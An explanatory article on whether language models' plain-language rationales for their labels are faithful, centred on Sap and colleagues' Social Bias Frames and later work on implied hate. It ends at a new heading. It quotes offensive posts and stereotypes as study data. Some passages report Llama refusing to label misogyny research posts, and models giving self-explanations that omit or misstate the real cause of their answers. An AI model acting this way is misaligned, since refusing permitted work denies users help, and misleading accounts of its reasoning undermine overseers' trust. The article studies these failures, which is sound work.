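# Plain-language reasons from language models for their predictions: how reliable they are, and why they fail

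## What it means for a model to give a reason

A large language model is a program that continues text. One common use is classification, which means choosing a label for an input from a fixed set, such as offensive or not offensive for a social media post. The same model can also write a sentence saying why the label fits. Researchers call a plain-language reason like this a rationale, whether a person or a model wrote it, and a self-explanation when a model wrote it for its own prediction. Self-explanations are easy to produce, and people can read them without technical training. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found researchers in medicine, law and autonomous driving who treat text of this kind as showing how the model reasoned.

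*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) studies what offensive posts imply without stating it. One of its examples is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." The post contains no insult, but most listeners take it to imply that women are less qualified. Suppose a model labels the post offensive and adds, "because it implies that women are less qualified." Is that a good reason for the label? Is it what led the model to choose the label? Would the model answer consistently with it if asked again? Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

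### Labels and reasons, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces both the word "offensive" and every word of the reason.

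Write x for the post, y for the label and ε for the rationale. If the label comes first, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

p(y, ε | x) = p(y | x) · p(ε | x, y)

The factor p(y | x) is the classification, and p(ε | x, y) is the writing of a reason for a label already in the text. Sap and colleagues built their system in this order. Their model reads the post, emits one token each for questions such as whether the post is offensive and whether its author meant to offend, names the targeted group, and then writes the implied statement, such as "women are less qualified". In training, the model learns to give high probability to the labels and implied statements that human annotators supplied. The training objective has no term that compares the implied statement with the computation that produced the label.

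### Highlights, free text and e-SNLI

A reason can also be a highlight, which marks words in the input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the move from such extracted reasons to free text, which can express reasoning that rests on unstated knowledge. In the example post, a highlight could mark "lower", "standards" and "women", but it could not state the implication, because the words "less qualified" do not occur in the post. Highlights are easier to test, however, because they make a claim about particular words, which an experimenter can delete to see whether the label changes, while free text has no equally obvious test.

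Free-text reasons became a large-scale research task with *e-SNLI*, a dataset by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). In the underlying task, a system is given two sentences and must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explaining this kind of inference. Camburu and colleagues took an existing collection of 570,000 such pairs and paid crowd workers to explain why each label held. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence that used them. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", labelled a contradiction, one worker wrote that holding a stick implies using hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. The workers saw the correct label before they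 wrote anything, so models later learned to imitate justifications of a given answer rather than records of how somebody had reached one, which helps explain why stated reasons and actual causes can differ.

Camburu and colleagues trained models of both possible orders. In the label-first model, a classifier picked the label and a separate text-writing component, which received that label, produced the explanation. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

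L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation,

with α = 0.6 in the version they kept. Adding explanations cost almost nothing in accuracy: 83.96% of labels were right, against 84.01% for the same classifier alone. The explanations were much worse than the labels. When the researchers graded the first hundred test pairs by hand, only about 35% of the explanations were correct, even counting only the 80 pairs with a correct label. In the reason-first design, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. Its best version got 81.71% of labels and about 64% of explanations right. That gap says less about the order of writing than it might seem to, since the better model also had an attention mechanism, which lets the writer look back at individual words, and the researchers had selected the label-first model for its labels. Without attention the reason-first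 model managed about 50%.

In another experiment, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the correct label for 66 of the first hundred test pairs. It can do this because certain words are associated with particular labels ("nobody" and "sleeping" mostly occur in contradictions). When trained to write explanations from the same sentence alone, it got about 7 right. A correct reason is therefore far harder to reach by this kind of shortcut than a correct label. But a model that gives a correct reason may still have used the shortcut to choose its label. In the label-first design, the classifier and the writer are separate components, so the classifier could rely on "nobody" while the writer produces a sensible explanation.

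### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined two terms that later work has largely kept. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning in reaching its prediction. They observed that many researchers conflated the two, often without naming either.

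A model might learn from its training data that posts containing "hire" and "women" are usually hostile, and so label them all offensive, even "we are delighted to hire more women". Suppose it flags a post that does imply women are less qualified, and gives that implication as its reason. The rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because the model relied only on the two words. "Because the post contains the words *hire* and *women*" would be faithful, but nobody would accept it as a reason for calling the post offensive. An engineer would still find it more useful, because it reveals that the model's rule is broken.

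Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an incorrect prediction can also come with a faithful explanation. A model that looks only for slurs, for instance, will label the example post inoffensive, and "it contains no slur" will be a faithful explanation of that wrong label.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried more about the opposite case, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They imagined a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Such an explanation may then be the worst outcome. Asking more people to evaluate it would not help, because people cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. On this argument, human ratings measure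 only plausibility.

Even for judging whether a reason is good, plausibility is only a proxy. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. For offensive language, the difficulty is that there may be several good reasons. One reader of the example post objects that it treats women as less qualified, another that it presents hiring them as a concession. A score that compares the model's sentence with a single human answer will penalise one of these reasons.

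Faithfulness, by contrast, depends on which model gave the explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) illustrates this with models edited to give different answers to factual questions. One edited model gives Berlin as the capital of France, and another gives London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, one "because Berlin is the capital" and the other "because London is". If the two explanations were swapped, each would be false of its new model, even though the answer and the wording would be the same. In the same way, "it implies that women are less qualified" could be faithful from one moderation model and unfaithful from another.

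More recent work has tried to make the definition measurable. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the actual effect of each concept in a question on the answer with the effect the explanation implies. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a yes-or-no version, in which an explanation should mention every factor that changed the decision and no others. This criterion is rough, because an explanation can mention the right factor and misdescribe its effect. The model with the crude rule about "hire" and "women" would pass on that factor, since it reacts to the word "women" and its rationale mentions women, even though its account of *how* the word mattered is false.

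A faithful reason cannot report the whole computation behind a prediction, because producing even a single token takes a vast number of arithmetic steps. Barez and colleagues therefore ask only for the causally important factors and a correct account of how they fit together. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued earlier that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, adds that people's explanations of their own decisions also leave factors out. This is a fair objection to demanding completeness, but a weaker defense of a rationale that omits a factor that would have changed the reader's mind about the label.

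### Reasons before the answer and after it

A model can give its explanation after its answer or before it. Zaman and Srivastava write these orders as y ⊕ ε and ε ⊕ y, where y is the answer, ε is the explanation, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The orders usually serve different purposes. According to *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (2025), an explanation after the prediction serves only to explain, while people ask for reasoning before the answer mainly to improve the answer. Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

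A reason written after the label cannot have caused it. At best it describes the cause. (The *request* for a reason is another matter, because it usually stands in the prompt before the label, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for explanations can change how accurate the predictions are.) A reason written first can do more, since its words are part of the text from which the model computes the label:

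p(ε, y | x) = p(ε | x) · p(y | x, ε)

But the post x still appears in the last factor, so the model may choose the label directly from the post. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one that passes through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the answer stays the same when an experimenter alters the reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary to the answer and looks more like something added after the answer was settled. The reason-first model of Camburu and colleagues removed the second route, because the network that chose the label never saw the original sentences. They argued that this gave more reason to trust that its correct labels came "for the right reasons". The design guarantees that the label depends on the explanation, but it does not make it any clearer why the other network wrote that explanation.

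A rationale can help cause an answer and still describe the cause badly. Suppose the prompt contains a biasing cue, such as a remark that an experienced moderator found the example post harmless. The model writes three sentences about the importance of high standards and concludes that the post is not offensive. Those sentences may well have produced the label, but the moderator's remark produced the sentences, and they never mention it. Barez and colleagues would call the steps causally relevant but the account incomplete. They also list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among their conditions for a faithful chain of thought, though they concede that it is not a strict requirement. This condition is harder to justify, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning.

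An explanation can also describe a model's reasoning accurately without having helped to produce the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining "explanatory faithfulness" as the accuracy of the description, whether or not the explanation contributed to the answer. The paper tests for it by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues argue that explanatory faithfulness will matter more as models improve, because a stronger model can do more of its reasoning in a single pass before it writes anything, so its explanations will less often be part of the cause. Although this is a forecast, it is a reason not to make causal involvement the whole definition.

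A description might also be accurate by luck. "It implies that women are less qualified" is what most people would say about the post, and a model trained on what people say could produce that sentence regardless of what caused its label. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore separates the computation that decides the answer from the later one that explains it, and examines whether the real cause of the decision has any influence on the later computation, even if the explanation doesn't name that cause.

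### Asking again

Because sampling draws tokens at random, another run on the same post can produce a different label, or the same label with a different reason. How much this counts against the first reason depends on what changed. "It implies that women are less qualified" and "it treats hiring women as a concession" are compatible, and both could describe something that influenced the label. A run that labels the post harmless is harder to reconcile with either reason.

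Standing by a reason also means acting on it in other cases. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men. The principle is a respectable reason, but it cannot alone have decided the first case.

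Agreement between a model's answers supports the faithfulness of its reasons less strongly than disagreement counts against it. The model that reacts to "hire" and "women", for example, could give the same false rationale on every run. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that many tests presented as tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, which is the agreement of a model's outputs with one another, rather than its inner workings. Inferring faithfulness from consistency assumes that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption without endorsing it, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it holds for language models, where removing a comma can change the prediction. *RFEval* (2026) requires both that the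 reasoning and the answer take the same side and that an intervention on the reasoning changes the side taken by the later reasoning or the answer.

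## Sap et al. (2020): explaining why a post is offensive

Most of the toxic-language detectors that Sap and colleagues set out to improve on gave only a yes-or-no answer, which left moderators with nothing to check. On their project page, they object that such tools have also backfired against minority speech. For instance, a classifier can learn to associate a dialect with toxicity and then flag harmless posts written in it. Sap and colleagues proposed the Social Bias Frame, a structured description of a post that combines labels with two pieces of free text, the targeted group and the implied statement. They hoped the free text would increase people's trust in a machine's predictions and encourage the writer of an offensive post to feel some empathy for the group it disparages.

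The paper, published at the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, defines the frame, presents a large corpus of posts with frames that people filled in, and reports a first attempt at training models to fill them in. Its main finding is that the models chose labels fairly well but wrote poor implied statements. The evidence about the statements is weaker than the evidence about the labels.

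### The seven parts of a frame

Five of the seven parts are labels. Offensiveness is the main one, and covers rudeness, disrespect and toxicity. Annotators judged whether a post could offend *anyone*, since earlier work had found that this wording catches more offensive posts. Intent records whether the author seems to have meant to offend. One of the paper's examples, a punning complaint about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names, counts as offensive but not as intended to offend. Lewdness covers sexual references, which a post can contain without offending anybody. Group implication separates an attack on a group from an insult to one person.

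If there is a group, the frame names it and gives the implied statement, a short sentence in a simple pattern such as "women are ...". The last label, in-group language, records whether the author seems to belong to the group, because a self-deprecating joke or a reclaimed slur reads differently when it comes from a member. For the example post about hiring standards, the diagram in Sap and colleagues gives these answers:

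| Part of the frame | Possible answers | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Intent to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | likely |
| Lewdness | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Group implication | yes (a group), no (an individual only) | yes |
| Targeted group | free text | women |
| Implied statement | free text | women are less qualified |
| In-group language | yes, maybe, no | none given |

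The frame can therefore give a reason in words only when a post disparages a group. For example, "You annoyed me every day for months", followed by an insult, gets only the labels "offensive" and "intentional".

Even when a post targets a group, the implied statement is a slightly odd kind of rationale, because annotators named the stereotype that the post refers to or implies, not their reason for marking it offensive. The two will usually match, but an annotator might dislike the joke about Korean names because it mocks people for their language, and still write "have weird names" as the stereotype. One advantage over e-SNLI is that the same person chose the label and wrote the text, whereas e-SNLI's workers justified labels that somebody else had chosen.

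### The Social Bias Inference Corpus

Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that under 4% of posts in ordinary online conversation are offensive, so they drew their corpus of 44,671 posts from sources where offensive posts are common. About 16,000 come from Reddit, mostly from three forums for deliberately offensive jokes, one of which supplied more than a fifth of the corpus. The Reddit portion also includes some 2,000 possible microaggressions, slights too subtle for a word filter to catch. Nearly 17,000 posts come from three existing Twitter collections for research on abusive language. The remaining 12,000 come from Gab and Stormfront, sites with documented white-supremacist and neo-Nazi communities, and from two forums that Reddit banned for inciting violence against women.

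The *Dataset Card for "social_bias_frames"* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, describes how the researchers filtered the posts. They removed replies, retweets and links from the Twitter posts. From Reddit, Gab and Stormfront they kept only single sentences of 10 to 80 words. They wanted posts that a reader could understand without context, which is sensible for annotation but excludes remarks that are offensive only as replies to something else.

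Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, annotated each post. Workers who saw no possible offence in a post skipped the questions about groups. The others picked the targeted groups from a list or typed in new ones, then wrote two to four stereotypes for each group. They were told to use simple phrases and not to copy from the post. The resulting dataset has 147,139 rows, each with one worker's labels for a post and, if the worker gave them, a group and an implied statement. The rows cover 1,414 groups and about 32,000 distinct implied statements.

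Any two workers gave the same answer 82.4% of the time on average. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because people who answer at random also agree fairly often, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On offensiveness, workers agreed 76% of the time, so D_o is 0.24. They marked posts as offensive in 44.8% of cases. Two people answering at random in those proportions would disagree with probability 2 × 0.448 × 0.552, or about 0.49. That makes α about 0.51, which is the value Sap and colleagues report.

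The average α over all questions was 0.45. It was highest for lewdness, at 0.62, where annotators agreed 94% of the time. They agreed just as often on in-group language, but the α was only 0.17. Only about 5% of those answers were yes, so random answers with the same share of yeses would already have agreed roughly nine times in ten. Social scientists commonly want an α of at least 0.8 before they rely on annotations, and set aside data below about 0.67. By that standard the corpus is unreliable, although Sap and colleagues point out that an earlier study of hate speech had reached only 0.22. They report that workers named exactly the same targeted group 80.2% of the time, but give no agreement figure for the implied statements, so it is unclear how closely two people would match on the task where the models did worst.

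Low agreement can come from careless work or from differences in what people find offensive. Sap and colleagues state that they took a US sociocultural viewpoint. They accepted only workers in the United States and Canada, and asked for the traits that US society associates with a group, usually wrongly. The workers were 55% women and 42% men, with an average age of 36. 82% were White, and 4% each were Asian, Hispanic and Black, so a largely White group was describing what posts imply about Black, Asian and Hispanic people, among others. An automatic dialect detector also classed 78% of the posts as White-aligned English and found signs of African-American English in fewer than 10%.

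Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, measured how much the choice of annotators matters. They recruited five people per post in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) to mark 980 posts from the corpus and 600 from elsewhere as hate or not hate. Each country's label was the majority vote. On the posts from the corpus, pairs of countries agreed 80.5% of the time on average. Over all 1,580 posts the average was 78.8%, and all five countries gave the same label to only 56.2%.

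Much of the disagreement behind that last figure has little to do with nationality. When Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five annotations at random, regardless of country, the groups' majority labels agreed about 81% of the time. Nationality therefore lowered average agreement by only about two percentage points, though it made a larger difference for some pairs, with Singapore and South Africa agreeing on 74.0% of posts. Labels also differed significantly by annotators' race and gender. These numbers do not carry over directly to the original corpus, which asked whether a post could offend somebody, a broader question than whether it is hate speech. They still make it hard to treat the answers of three North Americans as simply correct. A model's apparent accuracy also depends on whose labels it is compared with. On the same 980 posts, GPT-4 matched the American majority label 82.1%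 of the time and the Singaporean one 75.3%.

### One sequence for the post, the labels and the reason

Sap and colleagues used two early language models from OpenAI: GPT, from 2018, which had learned from a large collection of fiction, and GPT-2, from 2019, which had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. They fine-tuned both, meaning that they continued the training on their own corpus. To let a single model handle labels and free text together, they wrote each annotated post as one line of tokens. With markers described in words, and assuming that the author of the example post is not a woman, its line runs:

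> start marker | we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women | separator | not lewd, offensive, intended to offend, aimed at a group | separator | women | separator | women are less qualified | separator | not in-group | end marker

The researchers added ten tokens to the vocabulary, a yes and a no for each of the five labels. They counted "maybe" and "probably" as yes, so the model never learned to distinguish posts that are certainly offensive from posts that might be.

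Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(w_i | w_0, ..., w_{i−1}),

where N is the length of the sequence and w_i is the token at position i. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a confident mistake costs much more than hesitation. Parts of the frame with no value, such as the group for an inoffensive post, add nothing. The label "offensive" is one token in this sum and so is the word "qualified". A good paraphrase of the implied statement earns no credit unless some annotator happened to write it.

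With y for the four labels that follow the post x, g for the group, s for the implied statement and z for the in-group label, the probability of the whole frame is

p(y, g, s, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(g | x, y) · p(s | x, y, g) · p(z | x, y, g, s).

In-group language is the only label that the model generates after the free text, so it is the only one that the implied statement can influence. This order also lets early mistakes affect later output. During training, the labels before the statement come from annotators, but at test time the model has to predict them. If it wrongly predicts "not offensive", it will tend to leave out the group and the statement, because its training data follows that pattern. Sap and colleagues left other orders to future work.

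At test time, the researchers tried greedy decoding and sampling. For sampling, they drew ten complete frames and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With either method, parts of a frame can contradict one another. For example, a model might label a post inoffensive and then name the group it offends. To fix such contradictions, the researchers added constrained decoding. After the model generates a frame, the program recomputes the label probabilities given the text already written and searches for the most probable combination of labels that satisfies the frame's rules.

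Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.45 and "aimed at a group" a probability of 0.9. Taking the likelier answer each time would label the post not offensive but aimed at a group, which is inconsistent. If the two probabilities are independent, the consistent choices are offensive and aimed at a group (0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405) or neither (0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055). A rule outside the model picks the first and changes the label to "offensive", which makes it fit the implied statement. But the model wrote that statement after the label "not offensive", so the agreement is not evidence that the reason and the final label were connected inside the model.

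The repair changed very little. On the test posts, the scores for all four main labels were the same to one decimal place with and without it.

### How well the models chose labels

Sap and colleagues scored labels with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of posts the model flags that really are offensive according to the annotators, and recall is the share of offensive posts that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

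F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

On the test set, 89.8% of the posts that GPT-2 with greedy decoding flagged as offensive were offensive (precision), and it flagged 70.2% of the offensive posts (recall), for an F1 of 78.8%. The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 80%, which matches the sampling version's 80.5% on the development set, the posts used to choose between versions.

An F1 score is easier to judge next to the score of a program that always answers yes. Such a program has 100% recall, and its precision equals the share of cases where yes is correct, which the paper gives for the development set. The third column below is calculated from the second, and the last two columns are for greedy GPT-2.

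| Label | Yes answers, development set | F1 of always answering yes | F1, development set | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 42.2% | 59.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Intended to offend | 44.8% | 61.9 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| Lewd | 3.0% | 5.8 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| Aimed at a group | 66.6% | 80.0 | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| In-group language | 5.1% | 9.7 | 24.0 | never answered yes |

The most impressive result is for lewdness, where only 3 posts in 100 were positive. Sap and colleagues suspect that this label depends more on matching words with sexual connotations. The score for group implication may be worse than it looks. If the 66.6% in the third column covers the same posts as the F1 score, labeling every post positive would have scored higher than the model did. But the percentage may cover only posts that annotators found offensive, in which case the two figures can't be compared. Either way, "fairly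 good at labels" describes the first three rows much better than the last two.

The selection of posts also inflates the precision figures. On the development set, the model's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 7% of inoffensive posts. If its error rates were the same on a platform where 4% of posts are offensive, only about 30% of its flags would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because everyday harmless posts may be easier to recognise than harmless posts from a forum for cruel jokes. Still, an F1 near 80 on this corpus is weak evidence of how a moderation tool would perform in use.

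### Scoring the free text

Free text has no single right answer, so the researchers compared it with everything the annotators had written for the same post. They relied mainly on two scores that count shared words. BLEU comes from machine translation. The version here, BLEU-2, takes the share of the generated words that also occur in a human answer, p₁, and the share of adjacent word pairs that do, p₂, and combines them as

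BLEU-2 = b · √(p₁ · p₂),

where b is 1 unless the generated text is shorter than the human answer, in which case it lowers the score. ROUGE-L comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes an F1 from the share of each text that this series covers. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100.

If the human answer is "women are less qualified" and a model writes "women are more qualified", the model's answer means the opposite but still scores well above zero. It matches three of the four words and one of the three word pairs, which gives a BLEU-2 of 50. The longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order is "women are qualified", which gives a ROUGE-L of 75. "They lack the right skills" is close to the human answer in meaning but scores zero on both measures.

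On the test posts, greedy GPT-2 scored 77.0 on BLEU and 71.3 on ROUGE-L for the targeted group. It did worse on the implied statement, scoring 52.2 and 46.5. A third measure, word mover's distance, represents words as points in a space where related words lie close together. It measures how far one text's words must move to match the other's, so it gives some credit for synonyms. Lower distances are better, and GPT-2 again did worse on the statements, at 2.81 against 0.76 for the groups.

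The models named groups more accurately than they stated implications, though it is hard to say by how much. A group is often a single common word, and annotators picked many of them from a list. Sap and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller range of possible groups. In their results section they call the implied statements only "slightly worse", but in the abstract they call the models "not effective" at spelling out explanations. Without a score for how well one annotator's statements match another's, we can't tell whether 52.2 is far below human performance or fairly near it. Subtracting it from the 78.8 for offensiveness wouldn't be meaningful either, because F1 on a yes-or-no question and word overlap are different scales.

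The measures also gave conflicting results. On the development set, switching GPT-2 from greedy decoding to sampling raised its BLEU for the targeted group from 74.2 to 83.2 but lowered its ROUGE-L from 64.6 to 33.7. Constrained decoding raised ROUGE-L for both kinds of text on the development set and lowered it on the test set. Sap and colleagues concluded that no model was best on all measures. They warned that small differences in such scores sometimes correlate only weakly with human judgement, so they also read some of the output.

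### Generic stereotypes

The evidence against GPT-2's implied statements comes mostly from reading examples. Sap and colleagues present five development-set posts with the frames that GPT-2 produced using greedy and constrained decoding. In one post, the writer complains about all-female casts, then admits to never having noticed the hundreds of films with no female characters. Annotators wrote that the post implies women aren't good actors and can't be in leading roles. The model produced neither a target group nor an implied statement. The post contains no insult, and its ironic second half makes fun of the prejudice in the first. It is hard to tell what the writer believes, which may be why the model fails on this example, but it also makes the annotators' answers uncertain.

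Another post calls Hamas a terrorist group and comments sarcastically on its winning an election in Gaza. The annotators' answers include "muslims are authoritarians" and the idea that Islam promotes controlling governments. The model generated "muslims are terrorists". This is a common stereotype about Muslims, and the post does contain the word "terrorist", but its sarcasm is about elections. Sap and colleagues describe a pattern in which the model produces generic stereotypes instead of the implications of the particular post.

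The model did better when the answer shared words with the post. For a post that calls liberals liars and uses an insulting nickname for them, it produced "liberals are stupid", which one annotator had also written. For a post expressing hatred of fat women, it wrote "fat people are ugly", which the paper also counts as a success. But none of the human answers listed for that post mentions looks. They say fat people are unpleasant, all the same, less than others and not likable. People could disagree about whether the model gave a correct stereotype or another generic one, and the study had no panel of outside judges.

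Word-overlap scores barely reflect these failures. By the formulas above, "muslims are terrorists" measured against "muslims are authoritarians" gets a BLEU-2 of 58 and a ROUGE-L of 67, both higher than the model's averages on the test set. Any sentence that begins with the right group and "are" gets a good part of its score from those words alone, whatever stereotype follows. A model that mostly repeats clichés could therefore get similar average scores, and only reading the examples suggests that this model did repeat them.

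The researchers picked those five examples by hand and give no count of how many outputs were generic, irrelevant or right, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often. The explanation is plausible given the training. A stereotype that annotators wrote for hundreds of posts about a group becomes probable for every post about that group, and greedy decoding then takes the most probable words. On their project page, Sap and colleagues add that the task is difficult because several labels, the group and the implication must all be right at once for a frame to be correct. They expected more structured models to help. Some of the weakness may also have come from GPT-2 rather than the task, since both models are tiny by current standards. Later researchers have returned to the task with better ones.

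### What led to the label

All these scores compare the model's text with text that people wrote, so they are evidence about whether "women are less qualified" is a good account of the post. Sap and colleagues never tested whether that implication led the model to call the post offensive, and even perfect scores would not have shown this.

There are hints that GPT-2 used something simpler. It did well on statements that share words with the post, which Sap and colleagues link to earlier findings that language models rely on correlations in their data. They also suspect that it chose the lewdness label by matching words. If it chose the offensiveness label the same way, it might resemble the imagined model with the crude rule about "hire" and "women", even where every part of its frame was correct. The researchers could have checked this by replacing "women" with "engineers" to see whether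 the label changed, or by forcing the model to begin with the opposite label to see what it wrote next.

The implied statement, as the frame defines it, describes the post rather than the model, and annotators wrote it as such. But Sap and colleagues also wanted the text to raise trust in the model's predictions, and proposed giving it to moderators to "consider and verify". A moderator can read the post to verify that it implies women are less qualified, but she can't use the frame to verify that the model would not flag "we are delighted to hire more women".

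## How people judge the reasons and act on them

Sap and colleagues showed that GPT-2 sometimes wrote a generic stereotype where annotators had seen a more specific implication, but they did not count how often. Later researchers repeated the task with other posts and better models, and several asked people to judge the models' reasons. The judgments vary a lot with the question people are asked. Most readers accept a model's reason as likely, but the same reasons look much worse when someone checks them against the particular post.

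### Implied statements after 2020

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) report in *Latent Hatred* that nearly a third of the posts in the 2020 corpus are questions that set up a mean joke. For more varied material, they collected tweets mostly from the accounts of large US hate groups, then used a classifier and word lists to remove openly abusive ones, leaving tweets that express hate indirectly. Two annotators each wrote a target group and an implied statement for 6,346 such tweets, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on three quarters of them.

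The best version reached a BLEU score of 58.9 for the implied statement when averaged over the two human answers, and 75.3 when only the closer answer counted. If the first figure is a simple average, the score against the other answer was only about 42.5. Two people describing the same tweet evidently often used different words, so much of the gap from a perfect score may not be due to model errors.

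ElSherief and colleagues call the models "not effective" at detailed explanation in their introduction, but later call the results "promising". Their examples could support either view. One tweet tells Mexicans that they come to a white-majority country because they couldn't build one. GPT-2 explained it as "mexican people do not build things", which is close to the annotator's "mexicans are incompetent". Another tweet says that black people only seem to thrive in white countries. The annotator wrote that black people can't survive without white people, while GPT-2 wrote that they are inferior. GPT-2's explanation fairly describes the tweet's attitude, but it would fit many other tweets equally well. The task was also easier in one respect, because every tweet was hateful and so the task didn't require the model to detect whether there was anything to explain.

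Whether a remark is offensive can depend on who says it to whom, but the Social Bias Frame leaves this out. In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added the situation, the speaker and the listener. They used GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, to invent likely contexts for 13,000 offensive statements and then explain each statement in its context, including the speaker's intent, the implied meaning and the target's probable reaction. The model was given a few examples in the prompt, with no further training on the task.

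Three annotators judged a sample of 567 explanations. At least two called an explanation likely in 97% of cases, and all three did in 84%. But "likely" is a lenient standard that a generic stereotype can meet, so these ratings may overstate progress on the problem of 2020. Zhou and colleagues noticed that people tended to explain what a statement implied better than the model, which sometimes reused the statement's own words.

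The same model did badly at judging remarks that are offensive only in some contexts. Zhou and colleagues took remarks from a website that collects microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless and an offensive context for each. "That's a good girl", for example, is harmless from a parent to a daughter and demeaning from a male boss to an employee. They kept 344 cases on which three annotators agreed, half of them harmless. GPT-3.5 labelled 55.2% correctly, while always answering "offensive" would have scored 50%. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 153 of the 172 harmless cases offensive. It interpreted a compliment on being articulate as implying that people of color usually aren't, though the context didn't mention race.

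Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on GPT-3.5's explanations. With access to the context, it got 66.5% of these cases right, more than GPT-3.5 did. A version that never saw the context got exactly 50%, the same as chance. Three annotators also rated both versions' explanations of ordinary statements. All three accepted about 67% of the explanations from the version without context, compared with 75% from the version with it. The two tests used different statements, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model can do no better than chance at judging whether a remark is offensive in its setting and yet write explanations that people mostly accept.

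Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, took 2,344 hateful posts about women or feminists from the 2020 corpus, none containing identity slurs. They added 65 tweets from *Latent Hatred* and collected 1,120 misogynous Facebook comments in Italian. They then prompted two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), to state the assumptions behind each message and classify it as misogynous or not, and checked 150 outputs in each language by hand.

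The models failed to give a correct implied assumption 50% of the time in English and 68% in Italian. Sarcasm accounted for 26 of the 74 English errors. In one sarcastic post, a man complains that his wife gets angry at his pet names for her, since "sandwich making machine" is apparently sexist. The model's output described the post as being about the speaker and his wife, with no generalisation about women. Muti and colleagues conclude that the models relied mostly on common stereotypes absorbed in training and did little reasoning from the message, which is close to the 2020 diagnosis.

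In the English sample, 37% of the correct labels came with a wrong reason. For Italian, Muti and colleagues report that every correct label did, though their account of the Italian figures is harder to follow. Automatic scoring did not reveal these errors. The English statements scored about 0.82 out of 1 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning. Muti and colleagues read that as close agreement with human answers, even though half of the statements they checked by hand were wrong.

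Asking the models to state the assumption also changed their labels. Llama recognised 71.9% of the English messages as misogynous when it only had to label them and 61.6% when it also had to state the assumption, while Mistral rose from 41.6% to 68.5%. Part of Llama's drop comes from its safety training, because it often refused to answer and the researchers counted refusals as "not misogynous". If they had counted refusals as correct, its score would have been 91.3%.

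Both models were small even for 2024, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform now. But they do show that the weakness wasn't limited to GPT-2.

### When people disagree about the reason

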